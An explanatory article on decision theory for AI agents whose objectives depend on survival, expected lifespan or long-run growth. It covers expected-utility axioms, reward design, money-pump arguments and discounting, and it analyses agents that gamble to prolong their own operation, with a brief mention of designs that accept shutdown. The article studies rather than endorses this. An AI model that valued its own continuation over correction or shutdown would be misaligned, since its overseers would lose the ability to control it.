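# Risk attitudes of AI agents with survival-based or long-run objectives

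## What are a risk attitude and a survival-based objective?

A risk attitude is how an agent ranks a gamble against a sure amount equal to the gamble's average payoff. Given a choice between a sure $50 and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, a risk-averse agent takes the $50, a risk-seeking agent takes the flip, and a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. Economists developed these terms for people and firms, but they apply to anything that chooses between uncertain options, including software.

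A survival-based objective is a goal that depends on the agent staying in operation. A trading program may have to stop once its account is empty, and a robot once its battery is flat. A designer can define such a goal in several ways that are not equivalent. A chatbot mostly gives information to a person who then decides, whereas an AI agent takes gambles itself. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* warns that agents with reckless attitudes to risk can expose their developers to legal, reputational and moral liability. If an agent's objective excludes everything that happens after it shuts down, other people may have to bear the losses left out.

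### Expected utility and its axioms

The oldest rule for valuing a gamble is to take its average payoff. *Choice Under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1990) describes an eighteenth-century counterexample, the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds fifty cents to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed that people judge a gamble by how useful the money would be to them rather than by its amount. If usefulness grows with the logarithm of wealth, a person who owns $50,000 should value the game at about $9.

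Modern theory calls this measure of usefulness utility. For a gamble L that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is the probability-weighted average

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where u is the agent's utility function. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent ranks gambles by expected utility, for some function u, exactly when its preferences obey a short list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives four:

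- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A to B after someone mixes the same third gamble into both in the same proportion.

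Transitivity has the simplest defence. An agent with circular preferences would pay a little for each trade round the circle and end up holding what it started with, minus the payments. Continuity seems harsher, because it appears to require a person to accept some chance of death for £10. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, replies that people who reject that bargain in the abstract would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, even though crossing carries some risk of death.

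Most of the dispute concerns independence. Machina explains the case for it with a coin toss: on tails, the agent gets the same thing whatever it chose, so its choice matters only on heads, when it faces the original pair of options. Many people nevertheless violate the axiom. In one example Stefánsson describes, people choose between £2,400 for certain and a lottery with 34 tickets, 33 of which pay £2,500 and one of which pays nothing. Many take the certain £2,400. When 66 blank tickets are added to both options, many of the same people switch to the £2,500 gamble, although the difference between the options hasn't changed. No utility function makes both choices maximize expected utility, and philosophers still disagree about whether choosing this way is irrational.

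The theorem guarantees that some utility function u exists but does not specify its shape. The agent's preferences determine u up to a choice of zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The curve of u against money may be straight, flatten out or steepen, and the agent satisfies the axioms in every case. Knowing that an agent maximises expected utility is therefore not enough to determine whether it is cautious or reckless with money, or with years of operation. The theorem also does not describe any mechanism inside the agent. It shows only that the agent's preferences are those of something that maximises the average of u.

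### One gamble, two quantities

Suppose an agent pays for its own server, which costs $10,000 for the first year, $20,000 for the second, $30,000 for the third and $40,000 for the fourth. Part of a year costs a proportional amount. The agent cares only about its expected years of operation. It can take $50,000 for certain, or toss a coin for $100,000 or nothing.

The two options pay the same amount on average, but the certain $50,000 buys more time. It buys two years and eight months, while the coin flip averages two years, because $100,000 buys four years and nothing buys none. The agent therefore takes the certain money. It is risk-averse in money but risk-neutral in years, since it would be indifferent between the coin flip and a guaranteed two years.

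With different prices, the same agent appears risk-seeking with money. If the years cost $40,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000 in that order, $50,000 buys only one year and four months, and the agent prefers the coin flip. Its goal is the same, but money now converts into years at a different rate. Calling an agent "risk-averse" is therefore incomplete without specifying the quantity. Every expected-utility maximiser is risk-neutral in utility, but as Stefánsson points out, it can still have any attitude to risk in wealth, and can even be risk-averse over some ranges and risk-seeking over others.

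### Certainty equivalents and the shape of utility

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good. When u is increasing, Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, write it as

CE(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]),

where E stands for the average over the gamble X and u⁻¹ turns a utility back into an amount. In the server example with rising prices, the coin is worth two years, and two years cost $30,000, so the certainty equivalent is $30,000. The gap of $20,000 between that and the average payoff is the risk premium, the money the agent would forgo to avoid the gamble. With falling prices two years cost $70,000 and the premium is negative.

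A utility function is concave when its curve bends downwards, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. In symbols, for any amounts x and y and any probability p,

u(px + (1 − p)y) ≥ p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y).

An expected-utility maximiser with concave utility is risk-averse because the utility of receiving a gamble's average payoff for certain is at least as high as the expected utility of the gamble. A convex utility function reverses this inequality and makes the agent risk-seeking, while a linear one makes the two quantities equal and the agent risk-neutral.

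This account represents two different motives in the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but wants a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two, so expected utility theory has to give both a concave utility function. The difference between their motives matters for explaining their choices, though it may not matter for predicting them.

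Utility is bounded if there are numbers m and M such that m ≤ u(x) ≤ M for every outcome x. Concavity alone does not guarantee this, since the logarithm is concave but grows without limit. Concave utility can give the St Petersburg game a finite value when the prizes double in dollars, but if they double in utility instead, expected utility is infinite again. An upper bound on utility rules out such a game.

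Concavity comes in degrees, and economists measure it with an index named after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt:

A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w),

where w is wealth, u′ is the slope of the utility curve and u″ the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary unit of utility. Two families of functions hold some version of this index fixed.

Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), A(w) equals the same number α at every level of wealth. The standard form is

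u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), with α > 0,

and the certainty equivalent of a gamble X is −(1/α)·ln E[exp(−αX)]. This function has an upper bound of 1 and no lower bound. Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), the index multiplied by wealth, w·A(w), equals a fixed number η:

u(w) = (w^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) for η ≠ 1, and u(w) = ln w for η = 1.

A CRRA agent with η = 1 that owns $20,000 would pay about $2,680 to avoid a coin flip that wins or loses $10,000. If it owned $100,000, it would pay only about $500. A CARA agent with α = 0.00005, which has the same risk-aversion index at $20,000, would pay about $2,400 at either wealth level. The CRRA agent instead has a constant attitude to proportional gambles. At any wealth level, it would give up about 13% of its wealth to avoid a coin flip that raises or lowers that wealth by half.

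Neither CARA nor CRRA is a neutral default. *Retirement Wealth under Fixed Limits* (2017) reports that many consider CARA unrealistic for people because the aversion does not fall as wealth grows. In a related result, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that any expected-utility maximiser that turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. For machines, the choice more often depends on convenience or purpose. Udovichenko and colleagues use the exponential form because it keeps the mathematics of step-by-step planning intact. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses CRRA so that raising critically low rewards counts for more than raising rewards that are already satisfactory.

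### Decisions in sequence

Each gamble so far happens only once. An agent that tries to stay in operation faces a chain of gambles, and each result changes what it can do next. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in some state s, such as a budget of 40 units. It takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and receives a reward r(s, a, s′), a number the designer assigns to that transition. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

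The standard goal in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. An agent with this goal is risk-neutral in total reward. Udovichenko and colleagues note that it is indifferent between a certain reward of zero and an even chance of 1 or −1. Reward therefore differs from utility in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense, although the two coincide for an agent that is risk-neutral in total reward.

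Many designers also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, observe that machine learning researchers mostly choose γ for computational convenience, and they distinguish impatience from the risk that the agent won't be there to collect the reward. If the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step, whatever the agent does, an agent with no impatience will still weight a reward t steps away by γ^t.

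In a survival problem, by contrast, the hazard depends on the agent's own choices. In the model, the end is an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and after which every reward is zero. Ruin is the absorbing state in which the agent's resources are gone. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, give the agent a budget b(t) that rises and falls with its rewards, and stop the process when the budget reaches zero. If the reward r(t) is a loss larger than the remaining budget, the agent loses only what is left. It therefore experiences the clipped reward c(t) = max(−b(t − 1), r(t)), and zero after ruin. The agent has limited liability, meaning that it bears losses up to its budget and others bear the rest.

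### Four objectives

Let τ be the step at which ruin occurs, with τ = ∞ if it never does. Let T be the horizon, which is the last step that counts, and let W(t) be the agent's wealth at step t.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | the probability of still operating after step T, or for ever | P(τ > T), or P(τ = ∞) |
| Lifespan | the expected number of steps in operation, with or without discounting | E[τ], or E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)] |
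| Reward until ruin | the expected total of clipped rewards up to T | E[c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T)] |
| Long run | the average reward per step, or the growth rate of wealth, as T goes to infinity | lim (1/T)·E[r(1) + … + r(T)], or lim (1/T)·E[ln(W(T)/W(0))] |

Jarne Ornia and colleagues use survival probability and reward until ruin as objectives. They call an agent risk-seeking when it chooses by the gains from good outcomes and disregards how bad the others are. They acknowledge that this differs from the usual definition, which is based on the curvature of utility. Biologists have also long used growth as an objective. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, life-history theorists look for the schedule of maturing and reproducing that gives the highest rate of population growth.

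An example run shows what each formula measures. An agent starts with a budget of 5, and its first three rewards are +2, −4 and −6. The budget goes to 7, then to 3, then to zero, because the last loss can take only the 3 units that remain; someone else absorbs the other 3. The run scores 0 on survival over a ten-step horizon, 3 on lifespan and −5 on reward until ruin. The average reward per step tends to zero because the total stays fixed while the number of steps grows. The growth rate is minus infinity because the logarithm of wealth tends to minus infinity as wealth falls to zero. If the agent had lost all 5 units on its first step, its lifespan score would have been 1 and its other scores would have been the same.

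## Does pursuing survival make an agent an expected-utility maximiser?

Of the four objectives, survival has the simplest connection to expected utility. An agent that maximises its probability of still operating after a given step satisfies all four axioms, and the proof takes a few lines. The proof doesn't establish whether the agent is cautious or reckless with fuel, money or any other resource, and it fails for some related goals, such as keeping a line of descendants going. People discussing advanced AI often make a separate argument that agents which violate the axioms lose their resources to others and disappear, but this argument has weaker support.

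### Survival probability is an average

Let A equal 1 if the agent is operating after step T and 0 otherwise. The expected value of A is 1 × P(alive) + 0 × P(dead), which equals P(alive). An agent that maximises this probability therefore maximises expected utility, with a utility of 1 for being alive and 0 for being dead.

Write S(L) for the agent's chance of survival under gamble L. If a lottery gives the agent L with probability p and another gamble M otherwise, its overall chance is

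S(mixture) = p·S(L) + (1 − p)·S(M).

The independence axiom follows from this formula. If L offers a 60% chance of survival and L′ offers 50%, mixing each half and half with a gamble that offers 20% gives chances of 40% and 35%. The added gamble contributes the same ten percentage points to both mixtures, so it cannot reverse their order. Completeness and transitivity hold because the agent ranks every option by a single number. Continuity holds because the mixture's survival chance moves smoothly from S(M) to S(L) as p rises.

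For a single gamble this is almost true by definition. The result becomes more useful when an agent faces many gambles in a row, the case that Karni and Schmeidler (1986), in *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk*, analysed. As Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes their model, an individual chooses a gamble over wealth in each period, dies if its wealth falls to zero or below, and maximises the probability of surviving to the end. Let Vₙ(w) be the best achievable chance of survival with wealth w and n periods to go. Then V₀(w) = 1 for positive w, and for each earlier period

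Vₙ(w) = the highest value of E[Vₙ₋₁(w + G)] over the available gambles G,

with Vₙ(w) = 0 whenever w is zero or negative. At every stage the agent maximises the average of some function of wealth, so it behaves as an expected-utility maximiser over wealth although it cares only about being alive at the end. Robson notes that this function also reflects the gambles on offer. A given sum is worth more to an agent that can invest it well.

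The argument works only if the agent learns the result of each gamble before it acts again. Suppose an agent will receive either petrol or diesel and must first set its engine for one of them. If it knows which is coming, it is certain to survive, so the two fuels are equally good. If a coin flip decides the fuel, the agent has to guess the setting and has a 50% chance of survival. The independence axiom requires a mixture of two equally good options to be just as good as either, so the agent's ranking of fuels violates it. The agent's ranking of complete plans, each consisting of a fuel gamble and an engine setting, still satisfies the axiom.

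### What a unit of fuel is worth

An agent of this kind values resources only as a means to survival. The utility of an amount of fuel is the agent's chance of surviving with that amount, and the shape of the utility curve depends on the agent's surroundings. For example, a robot that must reach a depot might have to choose between one unit of fuel for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of two units and a 50% chance of none.

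| Surroundings | Survival with 0 units | With 1 unit | With 2 units | With the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit powers one search, which finds a depot half the time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | takes the sure unit |
| The only depot is two units away | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | takes the gamble |
| The depot is equally likely to be one or two units away | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | indifferent |

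The robot is risk-averse in fuel in the first row, risk-seeking in the second and risk-neutral in the third. Its goal is the same in all three, just as the server-buying agent's goal stayed the same when prices changed its attitude to money.

The derived utility is a probability of survival, so it can never exceed 1. A utility curve that kept steepening would eventually pass that bound, so if wealth has no upper limit, a survival maximiser cannot be risk-seeking at every level of wealth. It can still be risk-seeking around its current wealth, and an agent with few resources often is.

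Robson gives a similar account of the values in a chess program. The program cannot search to the end of the game, so it scores a position by the pieces left and a summary of their arrangement. The value it gives each piece might reflect how much that piece contributes to the probability of winning. A program whose only objective is to win thus comes to assign more value to a rook than to a bishop, just as the robot comes to assign value to fuel.

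### When a whole line has to survive

The indicator A describes one agent. Biologists and economists have also studied lines of descendants, where the odds facing each member do not determine what happens to the line. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, compared a fixed environment with a random one. In the fixed environment, members' luck is independent, and natural selection favours the type with the highest expected number of offspring. That type maximises expected utility, where the utility of a resource is the number of offspring it produces.

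In a random environment, members of the same line of descent can survive or die together. Robson's 2001 article retells an example by Cooper and Kaplan in which winters are snowy or clear with equal probability. In the extreme version, animals with white fur survive only snowy winters and animals with dark fur survive only clear ones, so an animal of either colour has a 50% chance of surviving each winter. But if all the animals in a line are the same colour, the line dies out in the first winter that doesn't suit that colour. If a separate coin toss determines each animal's colour, about half of a large line survives each winter.

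The growth criterion for such a line has two layers:

Σₛ πₛ · ln(average offspring per member in environment s),

where πₛ is the probability of environment s. Inside the brackets is a plain average, because independent luck cancels out across a large population. The logarithm is there because growth in successive years multiplies, so one disastrous year can undo many good ones. Heller and Nehama summarise the result as logarithmic utility for shared risk and linear utility for independent risk. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, refine the idea of shared risk by separating changes in the environment, which alter birth and death rates, from disasters that cut the population at once.

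This criterion can favour a gamble that is worse for each member. Suppose each member of one type has five offspring in a good year and one in a bad year, where good and bad years are equally likely and affect all members together. Each member of another type has four or one, decided by its own coin toss. Every member of the second type has a worse gamble, yet that type grows by a factor of 2.5 per generation, against about 2.24 (the square root of 5) for the first. Robson points out that selection may produce such choices, which no expected-utility maximiser that wanted more offspring would make.

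The action that gives an individual its best chance of survival can also differ from the one that best preserves its line. In an example by Bergstrom that Robson describes, gathering nuts is dangerous, so a squirrel that stores enough for a long winter has a 50% chance of surviving the autumn. A squirrel that stores only enough for a short winter has a 75% chance, but dies if the winter is long. If 1% of winters are long, a squirrel maximising its own chance of survival stores for a short one, which gives it about a 74% chance (0.99 × 0.75) rather than 50%. A line of such squirrels disappears in the first long winter. The line grows fastest if each squirrel stores for a long winter with a probability of 3%. Similarly, if a company runs a thousand copies of an AI agent that all depend on one data centre, each copy may have good odds of survival, but a single failure could stop them all.

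If the goal is the line's own survival, the expected-utility axioms hold for a one-off gamble over the fate of the whole line, but they need not hold for gambles that each member repeats. Suppose that each member has either two offspring or none. If the probability of two is 1, the line survives, and if it is 0.5, the line is certain to die out eventually. If one coin toss at the start decides which probability applies to every member for ever, the line has a 50% chance of survival. If every member tosses its own coin instead, each has a 75% chance of two offspring. The line's extinction probability q then solves q = 0.25 + 0.75q², which gives q = 1/3, so the line survives with probability 2/3. The line's chance of survival is therefore not linear in the probabilities that each member faces.

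*An evolutionary explanation of the Allais paradox* (2022) derives the paradox from the goal of maximising the probability of having descendants for ever. The paradox is the pattern of choices that people make in the £2,400 lottery described earlier, which no utility function can fit. Levy's *Evolution of Risk Aversion* finds that the same goal implies risk aversion very close to constant relative risk aversion. Agents with exactly constant relative risk aversion obey the expected-utility axioms, so the approximation must fail for at least some gambles of the Allais type.

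### Survival above all else, and survival for ever

A designer who wants an agent to do useful work as well as survive may rank survival absolutely first, so that work only breaks ties between options that are equally good for survival. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, argues that natural selection produces the same ranking of survival over growth. If a population's chance of surviving each generation is at most β, where β is less than 1, its chance of lasting T generations is at most β^T. This shrinks towards zero as T increases, however fast the population grows when it survives, so a slower-growing population that never risks extinction outlasts it.

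This ranking violates continuity. The agent ranks being safe with high output above being safe with low output, and both above ruin. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. But the agent prefers the middle outcome if the mixture contains any chance of ruin, however small, and prefers the mixture if it contains none. No probability makes the two equal, so no single utility function represents the ranking. The agent can still satisfy the other three axioms if it also ranks output by an average. In practice it would hardly ever consider output, since almost every action changes the chance of survival a little. For example, it would not cross a street for £10, or any other sum, if the money did nothing for its survival.

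An agent that maximises its chance of surviving for ever may have no reason to choose the safer course. With an unavoidable 1% risk of failure each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a millennium, but no chance of lasting for ever, which is also true if the yearly risk is 50%. If every option scores zero, the agent is indifferent between them and technically maximises expected utility whichever it chooses. Sinn similarly argues that when all populations run some risk in every generation, the probability that they all die out tends to 1, so a higher chance of survival has only limited significance for natural selection.

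One repair is to prefer whichever option has the higher chance of survival at all sufficiently distant dates. This rule ranks a 1% yearly risk above a 50% one, but it again violates continuity. Compare a certain yearly risk of 2% with a gamble that gives a 1% yearly risk with probability one in a million and a 3% yearly risk otherwise. After about 1,360 years, the gamble gives the higher chance of survival at every later date, so the agent takes it, even though either option leaves it with roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of still operating by then. Maximising the chance of survival to a fixed date T avoids this problem, but the designer must choose T, and a different T can reverse the agent's choices. Maximising expected lifespan also avoids it, with different consequences for the agent's attitude to risk.

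### Survival as a reward signal

Reinforcement learning needs a reward to add up over steps, whereas survival chances multiply. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, sets out a way to convert one into the other. Earlier designers of survival robots had mostly written rewards by hand, with no guarantee that the rewards would lead to survival. Yoshida assumes that each state carries a known, positive probability of being alive at the next step. Along any particular history of states, the chance of surviving throughout is the product of these probabilities. Call it s. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so Yoshida sets the reward to

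r(t) = ln P(alive at step t + 1 | state at step t).

The total reward along a history is then ln s, and a standard learning algorithm maximises its average, E[ln s]. The agent's true probability of survival is E[s]. Because the logarithm is concave, E[ln s] is never higher than ln E[s], so Yoshida presents the learning objective as a lower bound on the original one.

The gap can change the agent's choice. Suppose one policy gives a 40% chance of survival whatever happens. Another leads, with equal probability, to conditions in which the agent has a 90% or a 10% chance. The second policy gives a 50% chance overall, so an agent maximising survival chooses it. But the average logarithm of its survival probabilities is ln 0.3, lower than the first policy's ln 0.4, so an agent trained on Yoshida's reward chooses the first. The conversion has made the agent risk-averse over survival probability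 in exactly the way a CRRA agent with η = 1 is risk-averse over wealth.

The size of this distortion depends on how much survival chances differ between histories, and it is zero if they are all the same. If they are high everywhere, it is tiny. For example, an even split between 99% and 97% scores as 97.995% rather than 98%. The distortion grows over long horizons as the chances spread out. It becomes extreme when a state means certain death, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of entering such a state scores below a policy that almost always fails but never faces certain death. Yoshida's assumption of positive probabilities excludes this case, but a model in which the agent stops as soon as its budget reaches zero allows it.

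The reward at each step is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so the agent receives either a penalty or nothing. Yoshida's derivation adds up these penalties to the horizon whether or not the agent has died. If a programmer stopped the sum at death instead, the agent could avoid later penalties by dying early. A simpler reward of 1 for being alive at step T, and 0 otherwise, avoids both this problem and the added risk aversion, because its average is the survival probability. However, it gives the agent no feedback until the end.

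Yoshida tested the logarithmic reward on a simulated agent in a grid of nine squares. The agent's battery lost one point per step. Eating one kind of object restored five points, and eating the other kind, a poison, halved the chance of surviving that step. The agent was most likely to survive with its battery at 60 out of 100, and its chance of surviving each step fell to about 90% at 50 and 3% at zero. It learned to avoid the poison and keep its battery near 60, and its median survival time rose well above that of an agent acting at random, which never exceeded 25 steps. The experiment shows that the reward can teach survival in a small world. It does not measure the added caution, because Yoshida did not compare the agent with one rewarded only for being alive at the end.

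### Does competition eliminate agents that violate the axioms?

Another argument, meant to apply to agents with any goal and not only survival, is that agents that violate the axioms lose resources to others, so those that remain must be expected-utility maximisers. Harris, summarising a paper on the subject, cites Omohundro's 2008 version, in which an AI that did not maximise expected utility would accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss.

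The standard illustration is the money pump described earlier in defence of transitivity, in which an agent pays to trade in a circle. An agent that starts with $30 and pays $1 for each swap in a circle of three options loses $3 per round, so it has nothing left after ten rounds if nobody stops the trading.

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* investigates whether such cases can establish all of expected utility theory as a requirement of rationality. One possible situation is enough for that purpose, provided that the agent pays for something it could have kept for free and knew in advance what decisions it would face. A claim about survival, however, requires that someone actually offers the damaging trades, often enough to ruin the agent, and that the agent fails to notice or change its behaviour. An agent that refuses to trade with strangers can have circular preferences indefinitely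 without losing anything.

Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows that an agent must either be representable as maximising expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Defenders of the argument often appeal to theorems that supposedly establish this claim, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, contains no result about what happens to an agent that violates its axioms.

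Suppose an agent's preferences are incomplete because it prefers $11 to $10 but has no preference between a painting and either sum. It might swap $11 for the painting and then the painting for $10, ending up a dollar worse off. It can avoid this loss, even though its preferences remain incomplete, by never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a reader's review of Gustafsson's book, points out that the book's money pumps for transitivity and independence presuppose complete preferences. The review also mentions proposals for AI agents that would accept being shut down because their preferences are incomplete. Those designs would be unlikely to last if competition reliably eliminated agents with incomplete preferences.

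Some readers replied that Thornley's definition is too narrow and that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is naturally called a coherence theorem. One of them argued that denying that coherence theorems exist is like denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting on the grounds that nobody has proved Kenneth Arrow's assumptions. Thornley answered that he had taken the definition from earlier authors. The dispute over the name does not affect his main objection, because a theorem that assumes the axioms cannot show that violating them leaves an agent worse off.

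*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* offers a more modest defence. A machine much more intelligent than people might still go in circles somewhere, because avoiding every circle takes too much computation, but people would be unable to see it. It may therefore make sense for them to treat its preferences as coherent. This gives a weaker observer a reason to use expected utility as a model, but it does not show that the machine satisfies the axioms. The argument is also weaker for an agent whose mistakes people can find and exploit.

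Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects the argument. According to Harris, he denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict the behaviour of an agent that maximises it. The example of the robot and its fuel illustrates the third denial, since the robot makes opposite choices in different surroundings while satisfying the same axioms. Bales still thinks we can learn something from the argument's failure about how to model advanced AI.

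Satisfying the axioms does not protect an agent from ruin either. Suppose an agent's utility is linear in money, and it can repeatedly bet everything it has, with a 60% chance of doubling its money and a 40% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises its expected wealth by a fifth, so it takes every one. After ten bets, it has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left. This agent is a consistent expected-utility maximiser, yet competition would eliminate it long before it eliminated an agent with circular preferences that nobody was exploiting.

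## Is an agent that maximises its expected lifespan risk-neutral?

An agent that maximises its expected number of periods in operation is risk-neutral in periods by definition, as the server-buying agent was in years. It need not be risk-neutral about anything else, and it is risk-seeking about its own failure rate. If the designer discounts later periods, the agent becomes risk-averse in periods.

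### Double or nothing

The agent that repeatedly bet all its money at favourable odds has a counterpart that bets its life. Suppose an agent has L periods left, and someone offers it a 51% chance of doubling them against a 49% chance of immediate shutdown. Refusing gives L periods. Accepting gives 0.51 × 2L = 1.02L on average, so the agent accepts. If it wins, it faces the same comparison with a larger L, so it accepts again. After n rounds,

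expected lifespan = L × 1.02^n, and chance of still being alive = 0.51^n.

An agent that starts with 100 periods has an expected lifespan of about 122 after ten rounds. It has about a 0.12% chance, or one in 840, of still being alive, with 102,400 periods left. The expected lifespan rises by 2% a round because the few survivors' gains slightly outweigh the other agents' losses. An agent that maximised its chance of operating after period 50 would refuse the first offer, since it is already certain to operate past that point.

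The lifespan maximiser takes every offer if the number of offers is fixed in advance, but it has no best policy if the offers never run out. Stopping one round later always gives a longer expected life, yet an agent that never stops is certain to die.

Better odds only slow the process down. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability below one in 10^21, and dies that night.

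Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of valuing such tickets is reckless, timid or intransitive. Reckless theories rank an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough payoff above any sure payoff. Timid theories sometimes count an arbitrarily large gain as not worth a tiny increase in risk. A lifespan maximiser is reckless, since it would swap 100 certain years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of anything above 100 trillion years. An agent with transitive preferences can avoid recklessness only by being timid, which means that at some point it must turn down a vastly longer life because the chance of getting it is very slightly lower. Beckstead and Thomas find both properties implausible for many kinds of goods, so the doubling gamble alone doesn't show that neutrality in years is a mistake.

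### Gambling on the hazard rate

Agents rarely get to choose their lifespan directly. More often they choose something that affects their hazard rate, the probability of failing in the next period given that they have lasted until now. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the agent is sure of its first period, has a 1 − h chance of a second, a (1 − h)² chance of a third, and so on. Its expected lifespan is the sum

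1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … = 1/h.

Expected lifespan, 1/h, is a convex function of the hazard rate h, so the agent is risk-seeking over a lasting hazard rate. For example, suppose it must choose between a tested component with a hazard rate of 0.01 and a new design whose rate is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.015, which also averages 0.01. The tested component gives an expected lifespan of 100 periods, while the new design gives either 200 or about 67, for an average of about 133. The agent would therefore choose the new design over any tested component with a hazard rate above 0.0075.

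The agent will even accept a higher average hazard rate. A 1% chance of a hazard rate of 0.0001, with a rate of 0.02 otherwise, averages almost 0.02, twice the rate of the tried component. But it gives an expected lifespan of about 150 periods, because the one agent in a hundred that gets the lower rate lasts 10,000 periods on average.

These results depend on the hazard rate persisting. If a new coin flip set the rate at 0.005 or 0.015 each period, the agent would have a 99% chance of surviving each period and an expected lifespan of 100 periods, the same as with the tried component. A lifespan maximiser therefore has reason to gamble on lasting changes, such as untested hardware or a new operating environment, but gains nothing from fluctuations that average out.

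### What discounting does

Suppose the agent earns one unit of reward in each period of operation, and its designer applies a discount factor γ. A life of L periods is then worth

1 + γ + … + γ^(L−1) = (1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ).

A longer life adds only later periods, which count for less, so this value is concave in L. Writing γ^L as exp(−αL), with α = −ln γ, turns it into 1 − exp(−αL) multiplied by a constant. This is the CARA function, with periods of operation in place of wealth. The agent therefore has constant absolute risk aversion in lifespan. (A negative reward per period would reverse its preferences and give it a reason to shut down early.)

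With γ = 0.99, α is about 0.01. An even gamble between 0 and 200 periods is worth about 56 certain periods to the agent, so it would give up 44 periods on average to avoid the gamble. Because its risk aversion is constant, it would give up the same number to avoid an even gamble between 1,000 and 1,200 periods, which is worth about 1,056. With γ = 0.999, the original gamble is worth about 95 periods, so the agent is almost neutral. A discount factor that makes an agent cautious about lifespans of hundreds of periods hardly affects its choices between lifespans of tens.

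The discounted value of a life cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. A hundred certain periods are worth about 63, so the agent will not risk them on a gamble with less than a 63% chance of success, even if the prize is to run for ever. It accepts the 51% doubling gamble only when it has three periods or fewer left. If each year counts as one period, it makes the devil's first three trades and refuses the fourth. In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, discounting makes a reckless agent timid.

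An agent that discounts is risk-averse over the number of periods it survives, but it is still risk-seeking over hazard rates. This is because the discounted value of a life with constant hazard h is 1/(1 − γ + γh), which is convex in h. With γ = 0.99, the new component is worth about 53.6 and the tried one about 50.3. Discounting shrinks the new component's advantage from 33% to under 7%, but the agent still chooses it.

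An agent that doesn't discount is still risk-averse about how long its hardware would last, like one that does, if an outside event such as the end of a contract has a 1% chance of stopping it after each period. This is because that risk is equivalent to discounting. The agent is still risk-neutral about the time it actually operates.

### Does discounting come from risk aversion?

Economists have debated the same relation between discounting and the length of life for people. Their standard model goes back to Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. As Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, presents it, a person's expected lifetime utility is

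∫ s(t)·δ(t)·u(c(t)) dt,

where s(t) is the probability of being alive at age t, c(t) is consumption at that age, u is the utility of consumption and δ(t) is a weight that falls with age if the person is impatient. The model is additive, meaning that it values each moment separately and adds up the results. For a patient person with constant consumption, a life of T years is worth T times a constant, so the person is risk-neutral in years.

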